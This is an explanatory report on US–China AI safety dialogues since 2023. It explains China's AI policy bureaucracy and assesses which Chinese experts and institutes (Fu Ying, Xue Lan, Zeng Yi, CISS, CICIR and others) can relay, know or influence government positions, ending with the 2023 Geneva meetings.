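# US–China AI safety dialogues since 2023, and which Chinese experts speak for the government

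## Official and unofficial talks, and the Chinese bodies behind them

Since 2023 the United States and China have discussed the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in a few official meetings between diplomats and other serving officials, and in many unofficial ones between scientists, retired officials and company staff. Many of the Chinese participants in the unofficial meetings also advise ministries or work at institutes with links to the state, so Americans can find it hard to tell whether they speak for the government. If a Chinese professor argues at a conference that developers should have to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, an American listener could conclude that Beijing is warming to compulsory tests, that one academic favors them, or that Beijing wants Washington to think it is warming to them. The right conclusion depends on the kind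 of meeting, the professor's place in the Chinese system, and some things the American usually cannot see.

### Three kinds of talks

Official talks, which diplomats call track one, are public or secret meetings between serving officials acting on their governments' instructions. Only official talks can commit a government, and even then the government may not follow through. A US–China summit in 2006 produced a promise of official talks on nuclear weapons that was still unfulfilled fourteen years later, according to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), a review of a long-running nuclear dialogue by two American participants.

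Unofficial talks, or track two, bring together scholars, former officials and company staff. Participants can sign a joint statement, but it doesn't bind any government. In semi-official talks, or track 1.5, serving officials join outsiders but attend in a private capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the advantage is that officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas without their government having to take responsibility for them.

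People use the labels "track 1.5" (semi-official) and "track two" (unofficial) loosely. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for a US defence research institute, found no firm rule for telling the two apart. The nuclear dialogue that Santoro and Gromoll reviewed was called track two when it began in 2004 with only a few officials, and became track 1.5 as more attended. Reuters, in *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024), called a meeting in Shanghai that March both "semi-official" and "Track Two". A list of participants, when available, is a better guide than the label. Organisers usually close these meetings to the press and forbid participants to quote one another by name.

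### The party-state in outline

China is a party-state, in which Communist Party commissions direct the ministries. The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of the Party's most senior leaders, decides the general direction. In foreign policy, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, then combines proposals from the Foreign Ministry, the military leadership and the State Council (the cabinet), as Mokry (2025) explains in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*. Other commissions cover cyberspace, science and the economy.

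The most useful outline of how this works for AI is by Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which he published after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. He warns that his charts are simplified and that parts of the account are informed speculation. Almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries and agencies. The Party bodies above them supply political direction and approval and seldom work on the detail, but the real power is theirs, partly through reporting lines and partly through Party committees inside the state organisations. Six agencies matter most here:

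- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data. It leads in writing and enforcing the binding rules on AI, which include compulsory registration of models and testing before release, and it doubles as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also told it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this and outsiders do not know how well it works.
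- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds large research projects and advises leaders on where science is heading. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial uses of AI, and bodies under it set standards and test and certify products.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI. Its arms control department coordinates the subject inside the ministry.
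- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, has a part in testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities.

Even in official talks, a Chinese diplomat may be able to promise little. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the planners, the internet regulator or the army, and it relies heavily on outside experts to understand AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a briefing on the planned US–China AI talks. Sheehan sees the same mismatch across the whole system, where the people best placed to deal with Americans often hold little power and those with power often have neither the experience nor the wish to do so.

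### What "speaking for the government" can mean

People who argue over whether a Chinese expert "speaks for the government" tend to conflate four things: authority to commit the government, permission to relay its approved position, knowledge of its internal debates, and influence on those debates. An expert can have any of these without the others.

The authority to commit the Chinese government is the rarest kind. Serving officials have it within the limits of their instructions, but the scientists whom foreigners meet at AI safety conferences do not. Asia Society reviews the best-known of these scientists and concludes that none has formal negotiating authority, though some are influential in China.

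Permission to relay an approved line is more common, and Chinese analysts have used it for decades. In February 2000 Beijing published a policy paper that threatened force if Taiwan put off reunification indefinitely. The government then worried that Washington would overreact, and researchers at Chinese institutes told their foreign contacts that the threat merely restated existing policy. Glaser and Saunders describe the case in *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, a 2002 study based on their dealings with hundreds of Chinese analysts and officials. Wheeler adds that the Chinese authorities normally review prepared remarks for unofficial and semi-official security talks, and that Chinese participants have spoken of coordination sessions beforehand. The Hoover Institution reports that Chinese institutions have also needed central approval of the topics and the foreign guests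 to host such a dialogue.

When an official clears a speech, it means he found nothing in it that he needed to stop, which is a much weaker sign of government support than asking the speaker to deliver it. So if a Chinese university hosts a meeting on AI risk, a foreigner can infer that the authorities tolerate the topic, but not that they agree with what the professors said about it.

Participants tend to reveal what they know about internal debates only after many meetings. In the early rounds of the nuclear dialogue, the Chinese participants came with stilted talking points. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years before the participants would say that a subject was under review in Beijing or that officials were fighting over it. From the late 2000s, they began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Some experts also have more access to information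 than others. When Glaser and Saunders wrote, analysts at the institutes under the foreign and state security ministries regularly read diplomatic cables, while university professors did not.

Experts can also be well informed without having influence. By the mid-2010s, several Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue had repeatedly said they wanted official talks. They also said that Beijing was not ready, and one complained that it "was not listening to us", meaning the experts. An American who thought these participants spoke for the government would have expected official talks soon, but no substantive ones followed while the dialogue lasted.

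In an invented example, Professor Lin teaches computer science in Beijing and sits on an expert committee, a group of specialists whom a ministry appoints to advise it. The ministry asks the committee whether developers should have to test their models for signs of loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Lin reads the drafts and learns that one agency wants the tests while another fears they will slow Chinese companies down. She writes a memo that moves the committee towards supporting the tests. A month later, in Singapore, she tells an American audience that such tests are necessary.

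Lin knows the internal debate and has influenced it, but she has no authority to make commitments and nobody has asked her to carry a message. An American who reports after talking to her that China backs compulsory tests is therefore overstating what he heard. But if he dismisses it as one academic's opinion, he misses the useful information that a ministry has not settled the question and that someone it consults has taken a side.

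Suppose an official calls Lin before her flight and suggests she mention China's interest in official talks. She has permission to relay the government's message in that statement but not in the rest of her speech, and the audience cannot tell the difference. Whether she speaks for Beijing therefore often has no single answer, because it depends on the statement as well as the person.

### How advice reaches Chinese leaders

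Glaser and Saunders listed six routes by which foreign policy analysts reach the leadership, in rough order of importance: internal reports, small policy meetings, informal consultations, closed conferences, media appearances, and academic articles and books. Ministries also commission studies from institutes and individual professors, and some experts brief leaders in person. *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes* notes that the Politburo has invited individual experts to present at its study sessions. Experts can also reach officials through the foreign press. The state news agency Xinhua translated foreign articles about China for officials every day, so a policymaker could read an expert's remark to an American reporter the next morning.

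That list is more than twenty years old, but later work describes its main route, internal reports (*neican*), in much more detail. These are advisory papers that only leaders may read, and their appeal is that they bypass the bureaucratic hierarchy, according to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*. Taotao Zhao and Ke Xiao traced the steps for Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* by interviewing Party officials, scholars and university administrators. A scholar writes a short paper that sets out a problem, suggests a solution and names who could act on it. A local Party office or a designated think tank passes it up to the Party's Central General Office in Beijing. Staff there select and combine material for classified journals that circulate among top leaders. If a leader writes an instruction (a *pishi*) on the report, the officials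 concerned have to comply at once.

Chinese universities filed 8,878 such reports in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021, and Party bodies adopted a little under half of them on average. These figures come from a database for the humanities and social sciences, so they may reveal little about computer scientists. "Adopted" can mean that a local Party committee took the report up, and since the leaders' instructions are confidential, outsiders cannot trace most reports to a change in policy. Some research organisations paid up to 100,000 yuan for a report that drew an instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, when an average academic earned 117,000 to 140,000 yuan a year. Such payments reward experts for writing about what leaders already worry about. They presumably also give experts a reason to let foreigners think the leaders listen to them.

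Glaser and Saunders pointed to an analyst's post, expertise, personal connections and career as reasons leaders listen to one expert over another. Expertise can keep an analyst influential even after they leave a post. The nuclear physicist Li Bin left a weapons research institute and ended up at a university, but arms control officials kept consulting him because they trusted his technical judgement. AI scientists could plausibly have influence in the same way.

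Mokry adds that experts' influence depends on whether the state is seeking advice. From 2015 Beijing put money into think tanks and told agencies to use them, and analysts at provincial and municipal institutes with few ties to the central government helped shape its language on reforming the world economy. University scholars lost influence after 2016, when political controls on campuses tightened, though a few with close ties to the government still got ideas into official speeches. Her evidence is that ideas appeared in expert writing before they appeared in official rhetoric. This suggests that experts had influence, but scholars and speechwriters may both have been responding to the same hint from above, and rhetoric is easier to influence than policy.

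Institutes can also gain influence by reporting to the leaders early. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the first report to reach the leaders apparently came from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and it called the attack deliberate. Glaser and Saunders found that experts at other institutes privately thought a deliberate attack made no sense but would not challenge the official conclusion. A foreign visitor that summer could easily have heard that conclusion from an expert who privately disagreed with it.

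### What unofficial talks are for

Unofficial talks cannot commit anyone, but governments tolerate them and sometimes pay for them. One reason is that they let former officials and experts try out ideas before official channels take them up, a use that CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* describes. They also keep people talking when governments have stopped, and they help the two sides agree on what words mean. In the nuclear dialogue, reaching a common understanding of basic terms took four or five years. The Chinese side heard "deterrence" as something close to blackmail and looked alarmed when an American said that the United States wanted to strengthen it. Chinese participants in AI talks also discussed the need for shared terminology, as well as the charge that unofficial dialogue is "merely talking", in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast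 from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University.

Chinese analysts also often write reports for policymakers after meeting Americans, and these reports are more credible when the analyst has met someone senior. A remark to Professor Lin over dinner may therefore appear in her own words in an internal report.

The nuclear dialogue gives reason not to expect more than this. Washington wanted it to lead to official talks, but Beijing declined for fifteen years. After many requests, the Chinese side began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the semi-official ones were going so well. The US side suspended the series in 2019. Santoro and Gromoll still judge that it benefited both countries, since the Americans learned things they could not have read anywhere. Their judgment should be discounted somewhat, because both men took part and the US defence agency that funded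 the dialogue also sponsored their review. Wheeler is less enthusiastic and thinks such talks add to American understanding slowly and modestly, over a series of meetings.

The four questions apply to the American participants as well. The US side of the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024*, like the Chinese side, included former senior officials and officers, scholars and business leaders, and many such people still have contacts in Washington. Before each round of the nuclear dialogue, officials at the State and Defense departments discussed timing, substance and American messages with the organisers. According to The Wire China (2024), half a dozen retired American commanders met their Chinese counterparts in Beijing in November 2023, a week before President Biden met Xi, and Pentagon and White House officials had given them a question to probe about China's readiness.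 The commanders could promise nothing, but they were there partly on government business. The State Department knew about the March 2024 meeting in Shanghai but did not attend, and told Reuters that such talks could not replace formal negotiations. The American organiser was nonetheless preparing a private report on the meeting for the US government.

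## The Chinese experts, their institutes and their government posts

The same few Chinese experts regularly take part in talks with Americans about AI risk. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi belong to a committee that advises the science ministry. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are known for their work in computer science, and Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All seven have a tie to the state, which here means any post, funding, appointment or supervision that links them to it. Six have positions at Tsinghua, a state university, and Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also a state body. Because these ties are so common, Americans learn little from hearing that a Chinese expert has "government ties". It is more useful to know who gave the expert a post, what the work involves, and whether the appointment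 is still running.

Institutes' own websites can be wrong about which posts their experts currently hold. CISS's biography of Fu, *FU Ying*, still lists her as a member of the legislature, but the Paris Peace Forum says she left it in 2023.

### Two former diplomats and a security scholar

Fu joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978 and worked there for 35 years. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, and from 2009 to 2013 she was a vice minister, responsible first for Europe and then for Asia. She then moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. For five years she was the congress's spokesperson and chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee, and for another five she was the committee's vice-chair.

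Fu is no longer a vice minister, who can negotiate within her instructions, or a spokesperson, who states positions that other people have agreed. Nothing she says about AI therefore commits the government. She presumably still has former colleagues in the ministry and a good sense of what officials there would object to. She could plausibly carry a message, but this is not evidence that anyone has asked her to.

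She still represents China in some settings. In October 2026 she led the Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly in Reykjavík, according to *Events*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). That notice calls her the director of CISS, but the center's staff list names Da Wei as director and doesn't include her, so "founding chair" is the safer description.

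Xiao Qian, who usually appears abroad as a university scholar, was a diplomat from 2003 to 2014. According to CISS's *XIAO Qian*, she served in the Foreign Ministry and at the embassies in Russia and Britain, where she rose from third to first secretary. In 2015 she joined the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee and worked for the spokesperson's office, while Fu was both chair and spokesperson. In January 2019, two months after CISS opened, she moved to Tsinghua as well. She is now deputy director of CISS, head of the university's international office, and vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), where Xue Lan is dean.

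This history gives Xiao a better claim to understand official thinking than a typical scholar has. But first secretary is a middling rank, and she left the ministry years before governments began discussing the risks of advanced AI. Her writing also goes beyond repeating the official line. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official AI talks it had agreed to. She also described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand the most advanced AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the power to make policy.

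Sun Chenghao has weaker ties to the government. He runs the program on the United States and the European Union at CISS, and his CISS profile, *SUN Chenghao*, lists no past or present government post. ChinaFile mentions time at Yale Law School and at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group in Switzerland. Americans can reasonably treat his detailed proposals as his own unless he says otherwise. However, he has about a million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network that censors posts, which could give him a reason to stay close to official positions in public.

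### The science ministry's expert committee

The most important committee for understanding Xue and Zeng is the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology created in early 2019. *Translation* (2019), an English version of the committee's first document by the US think tank New America, dates the founding to March, but *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates it to February. Xue, the chairman, said the ministry wanted the committee to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation.

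It began with seven members. Xue came from Tsinghua, Li Renhan from Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun from Peking University, Gao Qiqi from a law university in Shanghai and Zeng from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen worked for the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi for Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who was not a member, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

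In June 2019 the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". They cover harmony with human values, fairness, sharing the benefits, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes. Under the safety principle, people should be able to audit, supervise and trace AI systems. Agile governance also includes research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". At least some Chinese government advisers had therefore written about these risks four years before the first US–China talks on them, and did not take up the subject in 2023 just to please foreigners.

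It is less clear whether these principles were the government's or the committee's. Liu called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government" and quoted Xue as saying that the government "wrote these principles". New America attributed them to an expert group linked to the ministry. There is evidence for both descriptions. The science minister had announced in May that the committee was drafting principles, so the ministry expected the document. But the committee published it under its own name, and the text contains no penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it.

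A year later, Xue was still relying on persuasion. He said more AI companies had adopted internal policies based on the principles but needed to do more, especially about users' privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). The committee later also issued a set of ethical norms for AI.

A seat on this committee therefore lets an expert propose wording to a ministry, and probably gives the expert some view of what the ministry is considering. It does not give the expert power over companies or a mandate to negotiate with foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration leads on binding AI rules, so a committee member could persuade everyone at the science ministry without a new rule being made.

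### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Xue's field is public policy. He helped lead Tsinghua's school of public policy and management from 2000 to 2018, in the later years as dean. He now runs both I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, an international graduate college at the university. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile dated July of that year, still lists him as head of the science ministry's committee. It also lists him as convener of a panel on public administration as an academic discipline under the State Council, China's cabinet. The University of Hong Kong's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* adds that he is a counsellor of the State Council, an advisory post with no administrative power. He also sits on a United Nations committee of experts on public administration, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026).

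Speakers often supply biographies like these themselves, so the profiles are good evidence that Xue still uses the title of chairman in 2026 but weak evidence that the ministry still consults the committee often.

Xue also belonged to a separate AI strategic advisory committee, which seems to have met rarely. One member said its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry. The committee first met in November 2017. After that, Chinese media reported only one more event that the whole committee attended, in February 2019, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Members may have advised officials privately in between. Still, a committee post can involve little work, and committees with similar names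 can have different roles.

Zeng is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and holds unusually many posts. *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on the website of his research project, BrainCog, lists him as a member of the science ministry's committee since 2019 and of the AI committee of China's national science and technology ethics body since 2020. He has chaired an AI ethics committee at the Academy since 2021 and is an invited expert at a science ministry research center on AI.

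Many of his other posts are foreign or international, and the page lists the UN's advisory body on AI, expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and an advisory council at Oxford. Zeng can look like an official or like an independent academic whom the UN happened to pick, depending on whether someone cites only his Chinese posts or only the others.

The two men's appearance in Washington in April 2026 gave a small demonstration. Tsinghua's account, I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), introduced Xue as dean of I-AIIG and Zeng as president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. Fox News (2026) gave those affiliations less weight and stressed the science ministry's committee. All of these titles were real. ("President" and "dean" of the Beijing institute appear to be two translations of one job.)

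Fox News also reported that one of the two had told TIME he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". The article garbles the names, but the context suggests that this was Zeng. If so, he was describing his own influence to a foreign magazine, and experts have reasons to exaggerate their influence to foreigners. His committee seats make the claim believable but don't show that he has changed a policy. The same article credits Xue with helping to establish a national AI safety body, presumably CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety.

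### The Wuzhen committee

In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration announced the Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the World Internet Conference, held each year in the town of Wuzhen. Jiang and Cao (2024) call it the AI Experts Committee in *China creates AI advisory body, with Alibaba Cloud founder as chief expert*. The committee first met on November 20, according to China Daily (2024).

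This committee is very different from the science ministry's group of seven. It started with about 170 members and had more than 190 by November 2025, including the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and a delegate from the American chipmaker AMD. Membership doesn't show that Hall speaks for Beijing, and the same is true of a Chinese professor who has no other tie to the government.

The people who run the committee are a better guide. The World Internet Conference, formally an international organization, was established in Beijing in July 2022. China Daily (2025) lists its founders as GSMA (a global association of mobile phone operators), two Chinese internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. Its chair is Zhuang Rongwen, who was also director of the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, when the conference's council met in November 2025.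 Zhuang chaired that session, at which the council confirmed new leaders for the AI committee, according to another China Daily (2025) report.

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and director of Zhejiang Lab, chairs the committee. It has three programs, one on standards, one on safety and governance, and one on industry. Zeng leads the safety and governance program, and BrainCog also lists him as a co-chair of the whole committee. In its first full year, the committee held more than ten meetings and produced three pieces of research. Its plans for 2026 included work on identifying and jointly managing the risks of the most advanced AI.

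Zeng's role at Wuzhen may therefore bring him closer to the regulator than his seat at the science ministry does. But Jiang and Cao describe the committee as a body that would promote China's view of how governments should handle AI, and Zhuang said it aimed to foster international cooperation. Drafting China's rules was not its main purpose, so its leaders have some license to explain Chinese policy abroad but much less say in setting it.

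### Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000 and later moved from Princeton to Tsinghua. Foreign scientists listen to him because of his work, and his reputation gives the Chinese government reason to listen too. Like the nuclear physicist Li Bin, he could have influence without a committee seat. Such influence leaves little public trace, so outsiders can easily overestimate or underestimate it.

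Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. He now heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national honor for engineers. He also joined the Wuzhen committee in 2024 and gave closing remarks alongside Wang at its plenary in November 2025, which suggests he matters more there than an ordinary member. He said there that the committee would take an active part in international governance and promote AI that benefits people. His language was diplomatic, and an American would learn little from it about his views or the government's.

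His standing as a scientist matters more when he discusses something he knows well, such as whether a proposed safety test would work. Officials might well trust his judgment on that, but they have no obvious reason to defer to him on whether China should sign an agreement about the test.

### CISS

CISS opened in November 2018 and has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Research*. It is the institute American participants are most likely to meet. Its funding and its supervision suggest different answers about whether it speaks for the government.

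CISS's *Support Us* describes a university think tank that runs "primarily with social donations", which in Chinese usage means gifts from companies, foundations and individuals. Clients can also commission research, and donors may get an event or office space named after them. The page does not name the donors, but it lists helping scholars to "amplify China's voice" abroad as one of the things a donation can pay for.

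Even if private donors provide most of CISS's money, the institute is overseen by a five-member management committee under Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee. Another member is the Party secretary of the university's School of Social Sciences. This is normal for a Chinese state university, where a Party committee sits alongside the academic leadership. It gives the Party a way to stop a project, but it doesn't mean that anyone in the central government tells Sun or Xiao what to say about AI.

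An unsigned founding message on CISS's website, evidently by Fu, gives the clearest statement of the center's purpose. It says that think tanks on international affairs "are not national decision-making or executive organs" but should serve the Party, the country and the people. CISS's two missions are to study world affairs and make suggestions for China's foreign policy, and to explain the country's policies to foreigners. Fu thought that being misunderstood was a problem for China and that its think tanks should do more of the explaining.

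CISS pursues both missions, the first of which suggests that its scholars advise the government and the second that they speak for it. When its AI team visited New York in September 2026, it took part in the unofficial talks with Brookings and also offered what CISS called insights into "China's policy principles and positions". Any summary of Chinese policy that a CISS scholar gave there was probably a fair account of the approved line, while any suggestion of a new kind of joint test for AI models was more likely the scholar's own idea.

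The institute also brings together people with closer government ties than its own. In May 2026, a few days after the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, Xiao moderated a seminar on AI risks and possible cooperation with the United States. According to CISS, participants came from the army's National Defense University, a research academy under the industry ministry, and Alibaba's research arm, among others. The institute's scholars can learn some of what officials are thinking this way, even if no ministry has appointed them.

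### CICIR, the Academy of Social Sciences and CAICT

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks. Western scholars usually describe it as attached to the Ministry of State Security. Geng Huichang, a former CICIR president, became minister of state security in 2007, which fits that description but does not prove who supervises the institute today.

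If that account is right, CICIR's analysts should be well informed, since institutes under that ministry had access to diplomatic cables when Glaser and Saunders wrote. But not every analyst would necessarily be a spy, and an essay from CICIR would not necessarily be a message from the ministry. In May 2026 CICIR published an essay arguing that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial dangers, and that only China and the United States could lead the world toward rules. The Beijing group Concordia AI included the essay in a collection of expert views in its newsletter AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), and warned that none of the views reflected official policy.

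People also move from CICIR to the universities. Da Wei, the director of CISS, earned his doctorate at CICIR and worked there for more than two decades, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*. Classifying him only by his present employer would leave out most of his career.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state research academy directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. This gives it a closer tie to the cabinet than a university has, but most of its researchers work in fields unrelated to AI policy. Fu and Xiao were both involved with its National Institute for Global Strategy. An older Tsinghua University page lists Fu as a former chair of the institute's academic committee, and CISS's *Xiao Qian* (2020) says that Xiao worked on setting up the institute from 2015. The two had also worked together at the legislature before they came together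 at CISS, so their similar opinions on AI should not count as two independent signs of the Chinese government's views.

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a researcher at the same CASS institute, publicly called for a new round of official AI talks. Four months later Trump and Xi agreed to hold them. Zhao may have known that officials were considering the talks, or he may just have wanted what many Chinese and American experts wanted at the time.

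The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does more practical work than CICIR or CASS. It tests and certifies AI systems with the AI Industry Alliance, a government-sponsored industry body. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, also leads the Wuzhen committee's standards program. Zeng is deputy chair of the Alliance's committee on governance and trustworthy AI, so the same small group of people meets in several of these organizations.

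CAICT does technical work for a ministry, so its staff probably know a lot about which tests Chinese companies already run and which standards are being prepared. If Wei told an American that a standard was on the way, that would deserve more weight than the same remark from Sun. But a standard for Chinese companies is a domestic matter, and CAICT cannot promise another government that China will adopt it or let foreigners inspect the results.

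### The state-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are state-backed institutes that build and test AI models. Their staff bring technical knowledge that foreign policy scholars lack.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted the Shanghai laboratory among 11 research groups that had done much of China's work on the safety of the most advanced AI. The laboratory's work included more than 200 published questions that test whether a model will help with biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks or malicious software, and a test of whether models follow Chinese values such as harmony. Its researchers can tell Americans how Chinese models behave, which is valuable whether or not any official has approved of the information.

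BAAI published the "Beijing AI Principles" in May 2019, three weeks before the science ministry's committee released its own eight principles. Gao reported in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that both laboratories also joined the association's committee on AI security. Its first 58 members included companies, universities and the state's internet emergency center. The members are organizations, so membership does not give an individual researcher a personal role as an adviser.

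In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List as a national security concern, so American companies need a license to export controlled technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, and it is not evidence of whether BAAI's scientists speak for Beijing when they discuss safety. But American companies and universities may want a lawyer's advice before they join a technical project with BAAI, and some will decide that a meeting is not worth the trouble.

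### The Center for China and Globalization and Concordia AI

The Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank that often deals with foreigners, is formally further from the state and calls itself non-governmental. But its founder, Wang Huiyao, has served as a counsellor of the State Council, the same advisory title that Xue holds. The title suggests some access to officials, but it does not make the holder's opinions government policy.

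Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety group. It calls itself a social enterprise, but that label doesn't show how it is registered under Chinese law or who funds it. Brian Tse is its chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng oversees its international work. The group mainly explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners and brings the two sides together. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists briefings for more than a dozen organizations, including Brookings and Google DeepMind. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow down in developing advanced AI if the United States did the same.

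Concordia can report what Chinese scientists and companies have said on that question, but none of its known ties would let it speak for the government. It needs the goodwill of both Chinese institutions and Western laboratories to do its job, which probably makes it careful about what it publishes. Its interest in safety could also lead it to give more space to Chinese experts who share that interest. Many English-speaking readers learn about the Chinese debate through Concordia's translations and summaries, so they should allow for these possible biases. It is still one of the best sources they have, partly because it keeps experts' views separate from government announcements.

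### What each tie supports

None of these ties gives the person or body authority to make commitments for the Chinese government in talks with the United States. The table therefore covers only influence, inside knowledge and permission to relay an approved position. "Likely" and "possible" are judgments based on the type of tie, and a person may have had private contacts that would change those judgments.

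| Person or body | Main tie | Permission to relay | Inside knowledge | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Vice foreign minister until 2013; in the legislature until 2023; founded CISS | Likely at times | Likely on diplomacy | Possible |
| Xue Lan | Chairs the science ministry's committee (since 2019) | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Zeng Yi | Sits on the same committee (since 2019); leads the Wuzhen safety program | Possible | Likely | Likely |
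| Andrew Yao | Scientific standing; Tsinghua post | Little sign | Possible | Possible |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Scientific standing; Wuzhen committee (since 2024) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Xiao Qian | Diplomat until 2014; deputy director of CISS | Likely at times | Possible | Possible |
| Sun Chenghao | Fellow at CISS | Possible | Little sign | Possible |
| CISS | University institute under a Party official; mostly donations | Likely for general policy | Possible | Possible |
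| CICIR | Reported link to the Ministry of State Security | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| CASS | State academy under the State Council | Possible | Varies by researcher | Varies by researcher |
| CAICT | Research body under the industry ministry | Possible | Likely on standards and testing | Likely on standards and testing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI | State backing | Little sign | Possible on technical matters | Possible on technical matters |
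| Center for China and Globalization | Founder's State Council title | Possible | Possible | Little sign |
| Concordia AI | No known government post | Little sign | Mostly second-hand | Little sign |

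## First contacts in 2023

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI well before 2023, mostly as a national security issue. CISS and the Brookings Institution held unofficial talks in neutral countries, funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). In 2023, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models also started meeting Chinese experts, as did computer scientists who feared that people could lose control of those models. Official contacts followed in November.

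### Company staff in Geneva

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The Financial Times disclosed the unannounced meetings in January 2024, citing several people who knew about them. Most public knowledge of the talks comes from that article and other outlets' summaries of it.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that specializes in conflict regions, convened the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's main AI companies, did not take part. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind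 received a briefing but did not attend.

The meeting was uneven because the North Americans could argue for changes in how their own companies tested models, while none of the Chinese experts, as far as the press accounts show, worked for a large Chinese developer. The Chinese experts could write to a ministry, but neither group could commit a government.

The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, and how to encourage investment in safety research. They said their ultimate aim was to find a scientific path to building more advanced AI safely. They planned to move on to technical proposals for keeping AI systems in line with laws and social norms. One person told the Financial Times that international standards were impossible unless "this group of actors" agreed, and that other parties would be easier to persuade afterwards. This claim is plausible for the North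 American side but less so for the Chinese side, because the Chinese companies that would have to apply the standards were absent.

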